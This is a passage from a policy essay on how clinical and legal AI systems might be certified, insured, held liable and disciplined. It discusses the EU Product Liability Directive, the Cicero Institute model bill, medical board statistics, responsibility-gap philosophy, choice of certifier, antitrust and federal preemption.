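Companies in the two-year provisional period that substantially comply with the act would also get a cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, disability and loss of enjoyment of life. Each state would set the amount, and the cap would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct. Compensation for lost wages and medical bills would remain uncapped. Such caps are common in malpractice law, but they reduce compensation most for people with little income to lose, such as retired people and children. This cap would also apply while the system is new and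 its errors are least known. Because the bill also protects medical directors, injured patients would have one fewer defendant to sue, though a director who was personally careless could presumably still be liable.

The bill's rules on evidence are a bigger problem for a patient than the cap. A company must keep a record of each version of its system for two years, so that the state can replay a decision. In many states patients have two or three years to sue, sometimes counted from when they discover the injury. A patient could therefore sue while the insurance still covers the claim but after the company has deleted the record. The rule also exempts parts the company can't inspect, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which may be the part that made the mistake.

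Insurers have become cautious about covering AI. In late 2025 several large insurers asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Many doctors' malpractice policies don't mention AI, which could lead to a dispute over coverage after an injury. Some specialist insurers do offer cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a model performs worse than expected.

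Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one big claim. They can price coverage for surgeons because one surgeon's mistakes are mostly unrelated to another's. When hundreds of hospitals run the same model, one bad update can produce claims from all of them in the same month.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles for the EU a question American courts are still debating. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless.

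The directive also helps her with proof. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or its link to the injury once she shows that it is likely. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of injury. The developer remains responsible for defects in updates it controls and can't use a contract to escape liability to her. Member states can no longer cap the total a maker pays for injuries from the same defect. If the developer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or representative there.

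A hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the maker's liability under the directive. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes emerging frameworks that would treat American hospitals similarly, with joint and several liability, so a patient could collect the full damages from either the hospital or the maker.

The directive leaves a gap for advice because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gives the same advice is software, so its developer couldn't rely on that ruling alone. The developer could still argue that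 the harm came from the information, and courts will have to decide whether that defence succeeds.

The directive also leaves claims against doctors to national law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. A European patient may therefore have a better claim against the developer than against the doctor, while in the United States the claim against the doctor is usually stronger.

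### Could liability replace certification?

Some people would let anyone offer AI advice without a license, provided that they pay for the harm it causes. Regulators then wouldn't have to predict what a general-purpose model will do. The developer, who knows the system best, would decide how much testing is worth paying for. Useful tools wouldn't wait years for approval, and bad products would become more expensive to sell. Lawsuits also force companies to release internal documents that a regulator might never request.

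The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than regulators do and when running a regulator is expensive. He argued that it works badly when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued. AI developers fit both descriptions.

Even without AI, few victims of medical negligence file claims. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, estimated the share at under 2%. AI might raise that share, because software keeps logs and repeats its mistakes, so one successful suit can lead lawyers to other victims. But people who use a chatbot on their own may never learn that its advice was wrong.

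Courts can also fail to compensate some harm even if everyone sues. Suppose a treatment normally fails in 2% of patients and an AI raises that to 2.5%. In 10,000 patients, the AI causes 50 extra failures. For each of the 250 patients whose treatment failed, the chance that the AI was the cause is only one in five. A patient has to show that the AI was more likely than not the cause, so all 250 would lose unless something in their records tied their own failure to the AI. A large randomized trial could detect the higher failure rate, and a certifier can require one.

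It is easier to make sure AI companies can pay damages than to prove they owe them. A start-up with little money has little to lose from a large judgment, and several AI companies have tried to limit what they owe by contract, as Doctronic did with its $200 cap. Compulsory insurance addresses this and gives insurers good reason to test a system before covering it. If insurers refuse to cover a system, though, the requirement effectively bans it, and insurers don't have to give their reasons.

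Compensation needn't depend on fault. New Zealand pays for injuries caused by medical treatment whether or not anyone was negligent, and the United States pays for certain vaccine injuries from a fund supported by a tax on each dose. A fee on each AI consultation could support a similar fund, and the woman on lisinopril would not have to work out which of three defendants should have recognized the word Aldactone. A flat fee would do little to make developers more careful, so the fee would need to be higher for systems that cause more injuries.

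Doctors already face both licensing and lawsuits, and the same combination could work for AI if legislators don't let certification block lawsuits. The EU's directive gets this roughly right, because breaking a safety rule counts against a developer in court, but following the rules doesn't guarantee that it wins. American law instead protects makers of the most closely reviewed medical devices from many lawsuits. Under a similar system for AI, a developer might accept a demanding license mainly for the immunity.

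## Can an AI system be disciplined?

Unlike a court hearing a malpractice suit, a licensing board can act even when no patient has been injured, because it decides whether a practitioner should keep practicing and on what terms.

Discipline removes human professionals who are unfit to practice, deters others, and corrects those who can improve. It also gives the patient or client a responsible body's finding that what happened was wrong, and sometimes it requires the person who did it to explain why.

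Removal and correction apply easily to software, since a company can switch a program off or rewrite it. Deterrence works only on the company, which may weigh the likely fine against the revenue at stake. Answering to the patient is the hardest part to reproduce. A language model will apologize if asked, but it loses nothing by apologizing, and its account of why it gave some advice may not match what actually produced it. If the patient is to get an explanation, people at the company will have to give it.

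### How often boards discipline doctors

Medical boards only sometimes achieve these aims. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) counted sanctions that clearly limit a doctor's ability to practice, such as suspensions, revocations and restrictions. American boards imposed an average of 1,245 a year, or 0.81 for every 1,000 doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. At that rate, about one doctor in 35 would receive a serious sanction during a 35-year career.

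The rate of serious sanctions depends heavily on the state. Ohio's medical board imposed 1.82 a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighboring Indiana's imposed 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. Some of the gap may come from poor reporting. Their data, from the National Practitioner Data Bank, show no serious sanctions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions by that board that year, not counting those it stayed.

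Few complaints end in a severe penalty. In 2025 Pennsylvania opened 3,678 medical cases, and the state's board issued 38 reprimands, 23 probations, 10 orders for further education, 20 suspensions and 1 revocation. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 3,938 new cases, the most ever, more than half of which alleged substandard care.

Many complaints deserve dismissal, and medical boards don't exist to punish every mistake, but they see very little of the harm that medicine does. Oshel and Steinbrook cite federal inspectors' estimate that hospitalized Medicare patients suffered 59,000 preventable adverse events in October 2008 alone. Boards mostly wait for somebody to complain. In the French cases analyzed in *Handling Complaints Related to Diagnostic Faults Before Disciplinary Bodies*, patients or their beneficiaries brought 63 of the 86 complaints, so a mistake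 that the patient never noticed would seldom have reached the panel. Boards can also be slow. MDLinx's *The limits of medical boards* reports on a ProPublica investigation of a Montana oncologist who kept his license for years while complaints about his treatment of patients grew.

Some offenses that medical boards punish have no real counterpart in software. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* examined 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 28.7% of the offenses, but about one in six involved crime, alcohol or drugs, or improper relations with patients.

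### From reprimand to revocation

The Cicero Institute's model bill gives the state most of the sanctions a medical board has. The hospital software that didn't recognize Aldactone as spironolactone shows how each sanction might work.

A **reprimand** is a formal public criticism. It stays on a doctor's record from job to job, but it doesn't change how a program works. A reprimand for software can only inform the company and its customers, so it should read like a safety notice and identify the fault and every affected version. A hospital could then check whether its own copy misses brand names. The bill also allows daily fines but lets each state set the amount, and a fine that would deter a start-up might not deter a large developer.

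**Probation** may suit software better than it suits doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook leave it out of their count because most of its conditions, such as a chaperone during pelvic examinations, are unenforceable. A regulator can enforce conditions on software by inspecting its logs. For example, it could require a clinician to approve every renewal for three months, much as Utah does with Doctronic's software now, and see at once if the company allowed a renewal without approval. However, the clinician will miss some errors.

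**Compulsory retraining** sends one doctor on a course that may or may not change her habits. For an AI system, the developer can add a table of brand names overnight, then rerun thousands of old cases to show that the fault is gone. The fix reaches every hospital that installs the update. Retraining the underlying model is riskier because correcting one behavior can damage another, so the regulator should require the whole set of tests again. It should also ask what caused the fault, because the developer might otherwise add Aldactone to the table and miss other brand names.

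Suspension and revocation are harder to apply to AI systems, because many people may depend on a system that is suspended, and software whose certification is revoked can easily be renamed.

### Suspending a system with a million patients

Suppose a system renews 90-day prescriptions for a million people, which is about 11,000 renewals a day. If a board suspends a nurse practitioner with 1,000 patients, her colleagues take on about 11 extra renewals a day. If it suspends the software, clinicians have to take on all 11,000. At two minutes per renewal, that is about 370 hours of work a day, or a full day's work for 46 people. If each patient needs a 20-minute appointment, it takes more than 460 people.

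Suspension could therefore do more harm than the fault. If the fault injures one patient in every 10,000 renewals, a week's suspension prevents about eight injuries but leaves some 78,000 people looking for another way to get their medicine. Some would stop taking it. A regulator that foresees this will hesitate to suspend the system, and the company will cite these figures to argue against suspension.

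Software allows narrower suspensions than a doctor's license does. The regulator could stop renewals only for patients whose records contain scanned letters, or only for drugs that raise potassium. If an update introduced the fault, the regulator could order the company to restore the previous version. A hospital's AI committee could also switch the system off locally, as Bressman and colleagues propose. Penn LDI reports that Bergman advises health systems to plan for retiring a tool as well as acquiring one.

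A license could require the company to keep the last safe version of its system ready to run and to pay for standby clinicians as its patient numbers grow, because these options have to exist before an emergency. Under the Cicero bill, a company that closes or loses its license must transfer patients' data to a custodian within 72 hours, but that doesn't provide anyone to treat the patients.

Discipline could also be too slow. The bill lets the state suspend a license when a system's safety deteriorates, but it makes every disciplinary action a contested case and doesn't explicitly grant an emergency power like the one medical boards have over doctors. Many states' general administrative laws would supply one. Without it, the system would process about 670,000 renewals during a 60-day proceeding.

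### Revoked, then renamed

A doctor who loses her license can't return to practice under a new identity. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank partly to stop incompetent practitioners from moving between states without anyone discovering their record, according to the Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026). An AI company can similarly hide a model's record by selling the same model under a new brand, describing a small update as a new version, or setting up an affiliate to apply for a new license.

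The August text of the Cicero bill is weak on tracking past discipline. It requires documents on the criminal records of the people behind a company but not on the model's disciplinary history. A company that wants recognition for another state's license must be in good standing there, but this helps only if the company that was disciplined is the one applying.

A revocation should therefore apply to the model as well as the company, and any later applicant should have to disclose which model its product uses. But applying it to the model too strictly would also be unfair. If 40 companies build services on one general-purpose model and one service mishandles drug names, the other 39 companies have done nothing wrong. The regulator has to find out whether the fault was in the shared model or in what one company built around it. A company that has fixed the fault should be able to reapply,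 as doctors can, if it proves what has changed.

### Records, registers and a person to call

To find the fault, the state needs the exact version of the software that treated the patient. The Cicero bill requires version records, called "Clinical Logic Snapshots", that include the system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its decision rules and its standing instructions. With these, an investigator could rerun the decision, which a medical board can't do with a doctor's. He could load the version that handled the woman's renewal, give it her record and see whether it drops spironolactone again. He could then replace "Aldactone" with "spironolactone" in the specialist's letter and run it again. If the drug now appears on her list, the brand name caused the omission.

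A replay also needs the record as the software received it that day, which the snapshot doesn't include. Because many language models give varying answers to the same input, one replay without an error proves little. The investigator would have to run the case many times and count the failures.

The bill's bigger gap is its exemption for models that a company gets from another firm and can't inspect. In this case the snapshot might preserve the company's instructions and dosing rules but not the model that misread the letter, which the supplier could retire before anyone complained. A legislature could close most of the gap without forcing suppliers to hand over their weights. It could require the licensed company to log the exact model version and raw output for every patient, and to buy only from suppliers that agree to keep old versions available to the state. The state could learn what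 the model produced from the log alone, but not why.

Bressman and colleagues propose that digital licensing boards keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them, according to Penn LDI. The data bank for doctors is confidential, so a hospital can look up a surgeon but a patient can't. There is less reason to keep software's records private, and small clinics without an AI committee would gain most from open access. But the database would be only as complete as the reports boards file, as Pennsylvania's missing suspensions show.

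Mandatory incident reports would bring in cases that no patient complains about. The Cicero bill's fairly broad reporting duty covers deaths and serious harm, including harm from a failure to pass a patient on to a human clinician, as well as "material" near misses, malfunctions and data errors. But the company initially decides what is material, and it may never learn that a patient went to the hospital three weeks later, so hospitals would have to report too.

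The bill also requires each company to name a Designated Responsible Official, who can bind the company, accept legal papers and certify its filings. This gives the regulator a contact but doesn't make the official answerable for the care, because holding the post doesn't by itself count as practicing medicine. England's arrangement for Garfield.Law is stronger because the named solicitors could lose their licenses. That is fair only if they can stop the software; otherwise they are another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

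### Is anyone to blame?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. This works for ordinary products. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the maker is. But the maker of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it ends up following and can't predict them, and the operator knows even less about them.

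One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its designers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it sometimes diagnoses cancer in a healthy person. He argues that it would be unjust to blame the designers for this, because they have done the best they could. Having an expert check each result would defeat the purpose, because the system is meant for places without one.

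Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers had warned that it might choose wrongly, and its commander didn't choose the target, so he argues that neither can fairly be blamed. The machine can't be punished either, because he assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and destroying an aircraft doesn't make it suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can't fully answer for their choices and whose commanders don't control them. Since someone must be able to answer for deaths in war, he concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons.

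Sparrow is right that punishing today's software is meaningless. Suspending it is closer to grounding a faulty aircraft. His conclusion about people is easier to dispute, partly because he limits it himself. He granted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, where an officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. Matthias's argument relied heavily on machines that keep learning during use, whereas a developer can freeze a version of a language model and test it.

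The developer of a frozen model can know that it will fail in about one in 1,000 cases without knowing which patient will be affected. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge as no guarantee against error, but it is useful to a disciplinary board, which can ask whether the company measured the failure rate, disclosed it and had good reason to accept it. The company then answers for its decision to release the system, which it controlled, rather than for a single output it could not predict.

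Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar argument about weapons, in a paper that Zac Cogley discusses in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. They argue that nobody is to blame if engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and an extraordinary storm destroys it. Likewise, an army may use robots that endanger civilians less than human troops would, if it has made the risk as low as technology allows. Cogley objects that a soldier who commits a war crime is guilty however well his army behaves on average. That is a good objection to judging people the way we judge bridges, but it matters less for software that misreads a letter.

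Organizations are also easier to hold responsible than any one programmer. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that the law already makes corporations answer for damage they cause, even when each employee acted reasonably. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold accountable either a dangerous AI agent or an associated entity, such as its owner. Matthias has also shifted his focus toward companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling businesses like Google and Apple.

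Cogley replies to Sparrow that punishment can deter, condemn, teach and restore trust as well as cause suffering. He argues that a robot able to register criticism and revise its behavior could benefit from punishment without feeling pain. He concedes that engineers might design such a robot to learn from a plain correction, which makes the punishment look unnecessary.

Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot, secretly controlled by the researchers, refereed a game and wrongly told players that they had lost. Afterward, 65% of them held the robot at least partly accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable. People who are satisfied with blaming an AI system may stop asking about the company responsible for it.

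The family of the woman whose heart stopped might want to know how long the software had been missing brand names, how many other patients it had affected and whether anyone had noticed. Suspending the program wouldn't answer these questions, and the doctor who approved her renewal in under a minute may not remember it. The company could answer from its logs, if the law required it to keep them and a board could compel someone to explain them.

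## Who should hold the power to certify?

A certifier that can make a company open its logs can also keep that company off the market, so AI developers and the professions both care strongly about who runs it. Seven kinds of body already do part of the certifying or have asked to. The table compares what each knows about the profession and about AI, whether it gains or loses from its own decisions, and whether it can stop a system that goes wrong.

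| Candidate | Knows the work | Knows AI | Independent | Can stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional boards | Very well | Hardly | No, most members compete with the AI | Can discipline professionals who use it, but has little hold on the company |
| Product regulators such as the FDA | Devices better than everyday care | Better than the other public bodies | Mostly, though makers' fees pay for part of the work | Yes, if the system counts as a device |
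| A new national office | Would have to hire people who do | Would have to hire people who do | Depends on who funds it and which department it joins | As far as Congress allows |
| State sandboxes | Only with a board's help | Somewhat | Partly, since states also want to attract companies | Yes, by ending the agreement |
| Private certifiers | Well | Fairly well | Doubtful, because members or customers pay | Only by withdrawing a seal |
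| The deploying institution | Very well | Varies widely | No, it gets both the savings and the lawsuits | Yes, at its own site |
| The developer | Patchily | Best of all | No | Yes, usually everywhere at once |

These ratings are rough, and a well-run hospital would do better than a badly run federal office on most of them. But knowledge and independence do conflict, because the people who know the most are those who prescribe for a living and those who sell the model.

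Utah's medical board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and called itself "best positioned" on the question, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board had a point about the drugs, but its members are much less likely to notice that an update has changed how the software reads a pill bottle.

A regulator that falls behind technically tends to hand certification work back to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and the agency did not fully understand the flight software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FDA could end up in the same position if it came to rely on what model developers choose to submit.

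A new national office could hire both kinds of expert, but its independence would depend on where Congress put it. Bergman favors the federal health department, which asked the public in January 2026 how it could speed up clinical AI through a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive" approach and received nearly 500 submissions, the National Law Review reported. In June, *U.S. DOGE Chief Leads Push To Integrate 'AI Doctors'* (Cortright, 2026) described an administration exploring chatbots that would take patients' calls and dispense prescriptions. An office there would be certifying products that its superiors wanted in use. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974.

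### Private certifiers

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with money from fire insurers. It had no legal power, but insurers and later building codes required its mark, and manufacturers complied.

The closest thing medical AI has to a certifying body is the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories", many of them inside large health systems, to test AI products. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress objected that such labs could end up judging their competitors. Brian Anderson, who runs the coalition, came from MITRE, a nonprofit that operates federal research centers and has to avoid commercial conflicts of interest. The coalition can't offer the same independence because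 its members sell and buy AI products. It has since worked on a standard label for these products, similar to a nutrition label, which developers fill in themselves.

Hospital accreditors have more leverage. Medicare accepts accreditation by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, in place of a routine government inspection, so few hospitals would ignore its rules on AI. In September 2025 it published guidance with the coalition on how hospitals should manage AI and said a voluntary certification would follow. The certification would cover the hospital's procedures and provide little evidence about the software's answers. Accreditation also has a mixed record. A 2018 study in the *BMJ* of more than 4,000 American hospitals did not find lower death rates at privately accredited hospitals than at those reviewed by state inspectors.

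When a manufacturer chooses and pays its own certifier, the certifier can miss fraud, as happened in Europe with breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French firm that was filling its implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

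UL's early backers were insurers who paid for fire damage, so they wanted strict tests. Malpractice insurers are in a similar position with medical AI, and a certifier that answered to them would have more reason to fail a product than one that answered to vendors. The Cicero Institute's model bill lets a state accept outside certification but doesn't address who may pay for it.

### Does licensing protect patients or doctors?

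In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that American doctors used licensing to limit their own numbers. State boards admitted only graduates of approved medical schools, and the American Medical Association strongly influenced which schools were approved. If the state had to do anything, Friedman preferred that it certify competent doctors and leave patients free to see uncertified ones.

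In a 2016 paper, Morris Kleiner, an economist at the University of Minnesota, and three colleagues compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe independently with states that required a doctor's involvement. The stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3 to 16%. Infant deaths and malpractice premiums, both crude measures of quality, were no lower under those rules.

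The standard reply, which draws heavily on Kenneth Arrow's 1963 work on the economics of medical care, is that patients can't judge what they are buying. A patient whose cough clears up can't tell whether the antibiotic cured it, so a careless doctor can charge less than a careful one and keep his patients. There is also evidence for this side. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found in 2020 that maternal deaths fell by about 6 or 7% where American states and cities began to require licenses for midwives in the early twentieth century.

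These findings are reasonably consistent. Many midwives then had little formal training, and a minimum standard removed some of the worst. Nurse practitioners already had a graduate education and a license, so further restrictions added costs without a visible gain. Medical AI looks more like the early midwives, because buyers have no trusted way to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. That supports a minimum standard for AI, but not a rule that a doctor must always be involved, which is the kind of rule Kleiner and his colleagues studied.

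Licensing AI could create new incumbents. Suppose the testing and paperwork cost $5 million. A company with a million prescription renewals would spend $5 on each, more than the $4 that Doctronic charged patients. A start-up with 10,000 renewals would spend $500 on each. Companies that had paid would have an incentive to keep the process expensive.

### The North Carolina dentists

American antitrust law limits what licensing boards can do to their members' competitors. In the early 2000s, people without dental licenses began whitening teeth in North Carolina for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices. Six of the board's eight members had to be practicing dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and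 the whiteners left the market.

The FTC, which enforces antitrust law, charged North Carolina's dental board with restraining trade. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune from antitrust law, as states normally are. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. It held that when active members of a profession control its board, the board is immune only if it is carrying out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not work in the market affected. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that states had staffed medical boards with doctors since the nineteenth century, and that the majority hadn't explained how many members amount to control.

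If a medical board made up mostly of doctors sends an AI company a letter threatening prosecution, and no state official has reviewed the letter, the company can sue and the board can't claim antitrust immunity. The board might still win, because losing immunity doesn't mean it broke the law. But patient safety would be a difficult defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

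Texas came close to this situation. In 2015 its medical board adopted a rule that usually required doctors to examine new patients face to face before prescribing. Teladoc, whose doctors worked by phone, sued under antitrust law, and a federal judge blocked the rule before it took effect. The legislature passed a more permissive telemedicine law in 2017, and Teladoc dropped the case.

A board that wants to keep AI out can lower its antitrust risk in several ways. It can ask the legislature for a statute, since lobbying is legal and the state's own laws are immune from antitrust challenges. The Illinois ban on AI therapy is a statute, so the dental ruling doesn't threaten it. A board can also advise a state official who makes the decision, which is roughly how Utah works. Disciplining one doctor for using AI carelessly would rarely raise an antitrust problem.

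The ruling guards against only one kind of capture. The Cicero bill's two-thirds rule lets four members of the advisory board block a restriction on AI providers, and the August text doesn't bar people with a stake in an AI company from the four at-large seats. If people with such a stake filled those seats and voted down a safety rule, antitrust law would be little help, because letting a product onto the market doesn't restrain trade.

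### Who is lobbying for what

The January version of the Cicero Institute's proposal, the *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026), openly promised to protect entrepreneurs from "turf wars" with human professions and to turn clinical AI into "a billable service". Under the later bill, insurers could not refuse to pay for a service only because a licensed AI provider had delivered it. In another summary, the institute recommends the law to states as an "Anti-California" strategy for attracting capital. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also runs 8VC, a venture capital firm that invests in health care.

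AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* reports that the institute's lobbyists have spoken in favor of the bill in Iowa and Idaho, and that Montana may be next. AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses, is a party to the dispute. Nonalgorithmic reports that lobbyists are organizing campaigns in several states for the 2027 legislative sessions.

AI companies are also lobbying in Washington. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that developers of agentic health care systems, which carry out tasks on their own, want federal officials to create one national license, arguing that state-by-state approval slows them down. In its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market group, accused the FDA of treating merely supportive tools as devices without new safety data, and cited pilots in which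 AI cut diagnostic errors by 20%. Pilots are the most favorable setting for such a figure, but it is reasonable to ask the FDA for evidence.

The professions also have a long record of lobbying over who may do their work. The AMA (2024) said that it had worked with state and specialty societies that year to defeat more than 80 bills widening what nonphysicians may do, and nine states rejected bills on physician assistants. Its June 2026 policy that AI tools should work under the treating physician grew out of a request from Texas, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. AFT, a union that represents nurses, fears that hospitals could use the bill's language against protecting professions to attack minimum-staffing rules.

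The AMA used much the same arguments against nurse practitioners, and research such as Kleiner's has not supported them, so its warnings about AI deserve some skepticism. But they shouldn't be dismissed, because states had decades of experience with nurse practitioners before they loosened the rules, and no state has comparable experience with autonomous AI. The companies' claims deserve at least as much skepticism, since the companies hold most of the data that could test them.

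### Fifty standards or one

Seven states ban AI therapy, by Ruder's count, while Utah lets AI help renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Anderson told Tanner that companies could face "50 different hoops", and that nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a tool that detects sepsis. His coalition is working with states to make their answers more consistent. Bressman argued in his interview with Penn LDI that fragmentation doesn't serve patients, providers or developers.

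Separate state programs also waste evidence. Finding out whether software catches dangerous potassium levels could take 60,000 ordinary renewals. If 12 states each monitored 5,000 and defined errors differently, none would learn much, and they could not easily pool their results.

The argument for letting states set their own rules is that they move faster. Kimberly Horvath, a senior attorney at the AMA, called them "laboratories" for policies that later reach the federal level, in AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*. The metaphor comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who defended Oklahoma's right to require a license to sell ice, a rule that protected existing ice companies. Utah learned within months that its drug list was too long, while a federal office might have needed years to reach its first decision. But results are hard to compare without common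 measurements, and Utah alone has used a 98% pass mark for one company, 95% for another and none for Doctronic.

The Cicero bill would cut the experiments short. A state that passes it would have to license any company with an unrestricted license for a similar service in another state, unless the director finds that the other state protects patients materially less, that the company is in trouble there, or that the company wants a wider scope. A company admitted this way would generally skip the two-year provisional period. A license from one lenient state could therefore get a company into many others, and each of those states would have to justify a refusal.

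Doctors already take a national examination and hold state licenses, and a compact among most states speeds up the paperwork. Bergman proposes a similar arrangement for AI, telling Penn LDI that states should not certify clinical competence and should concentrate on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. That seems the most workable split. A potassium level of 5.9 is equally dangerous in Idaho and Ohio, but the distance to the nearest hospital differs, and a state may reasonably want more supervision where help is far away. Law has no real national option, because each state's highest court usually controls its bar.

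### Overriding state law

Only Congress can deliberately displace a whole field of state AI law, and so far it has declined. The House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The House text exempted state laws that make it easier to deploy AI, so it would probably have blocked the Illinois therapy ban but not Utah's sandbox.

In an order that December, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge burdensome state laws and asked Congress for a national framework, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). The Commerce Department was supposed to evaluate state laws by March 11, 2026, but hadn't published the evaluation by the middle of the year. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds that the order probably contributed to a lawsuit over Colorado's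 AI law, but the Justice Department had otherwise not acted.

The pressure still had some effect in Colorado, whose law the order named as onerous. Legislators had already postponed the law under strong lobbying from the technology industry, and they rewrote it in May 2026, shortly after two constitutional challenges. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) also mentions the governor's own doubts, which went back to the day he signed the original, so White House pressure was not the only cause.

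The administration has since published a legislative framework with seven priorities, one of which is preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Baker Donelson's *Federal AI Framework and Trump America AI Act* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has circulated a draft bill. Neither document changes any state law by itself. Bergman accepts preemption "only when it comes with a real federal standard". Without one, medicine would be worse off than under the patchwork of state laws, because a health chatbot that avoids FDA oversight by being marketed as a wellness product would escape state oversight too.

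### Model, product or site

A certifier also has to decide whether to certify a model such as GPT-4o, a product built on it, such as a prescription service, or the product's use at one site, such as a clinic in Utah. Federal policy has started with models. A June 2026 executive order proposed voluntary pre-release review of the most powerful models that affect national security. Bergman told Penn LDI that the model is the wrong level for overseeing autonomous clinical AI, because the risk arises where somebody deploys it.

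The evidence from medicine mostly supports him. In the Oxford study, models that easily recognized conditions on their own did badly when members of the public typed the questions. But the software that failed to recognize the brand name Aldactone had the same gap in every hospital, and a product review could have found it once for everyone. The gap became dangerous only where outside letters arrived as scans and nobody reread them, and a local check would have shown which hospitals depended on scans.

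Cost is another reason for the same division. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each used 20 AI products, fully reviewing every product at every site would take 120,000 reviews. A local check therefore has to be short, such as running the product on a few hundred of the hospital's own past cases. The hospital would have to do most of this itself, which is a problem because it has already paid for the product. It should at least have to send the results to someone else.

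His claim works less well in law. An invented case is false in every law office, so one central test for invented citations would serve them all. Legal rules do vary by state. A creditor usually has three years to sue over a credit card debt in New York and five in Illinois, and the man with the old debt could lose his case if a chatbot confuses the two limits. A product test can cover this by asking the same question for all 50 states.

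Public chatbots are a harder case because no institution deploys them at a particular site. Graciela Dela Torre used ChatGPT by herself, and no firm or court had chosen or validated it for her, or could switch it off. Certifying only institutional deployments would miss the people with the least protection. For them, only the product can be certified, with the developer treated as the deployer.

Military cases support Bergman's argument most strongly. At Minab the missile worked but the target data was wrong. A laboratory test of the model would not have revealed that a school had been walled off from a naval base for a decade. Targeting software that does well in a desert exercise may also fail in a crowded city. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring another review when an autonomous weapon's surroundings change substantially, but it doesn't cover software that only ranks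 targets.

An army can't spend months validating a system before each campaign. It could instead certify conditions of use: how old the target data may be, how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, and what happens when a public map disagrees with the target list. Someone then has to check during the war that units are meeting these conditions. The Pentagon already certifies the systems it uses, and a commander in the middle of a campaign is even less able to judge his own software impartially. An inspector general or a team from another command would at least not be working to his deadline.
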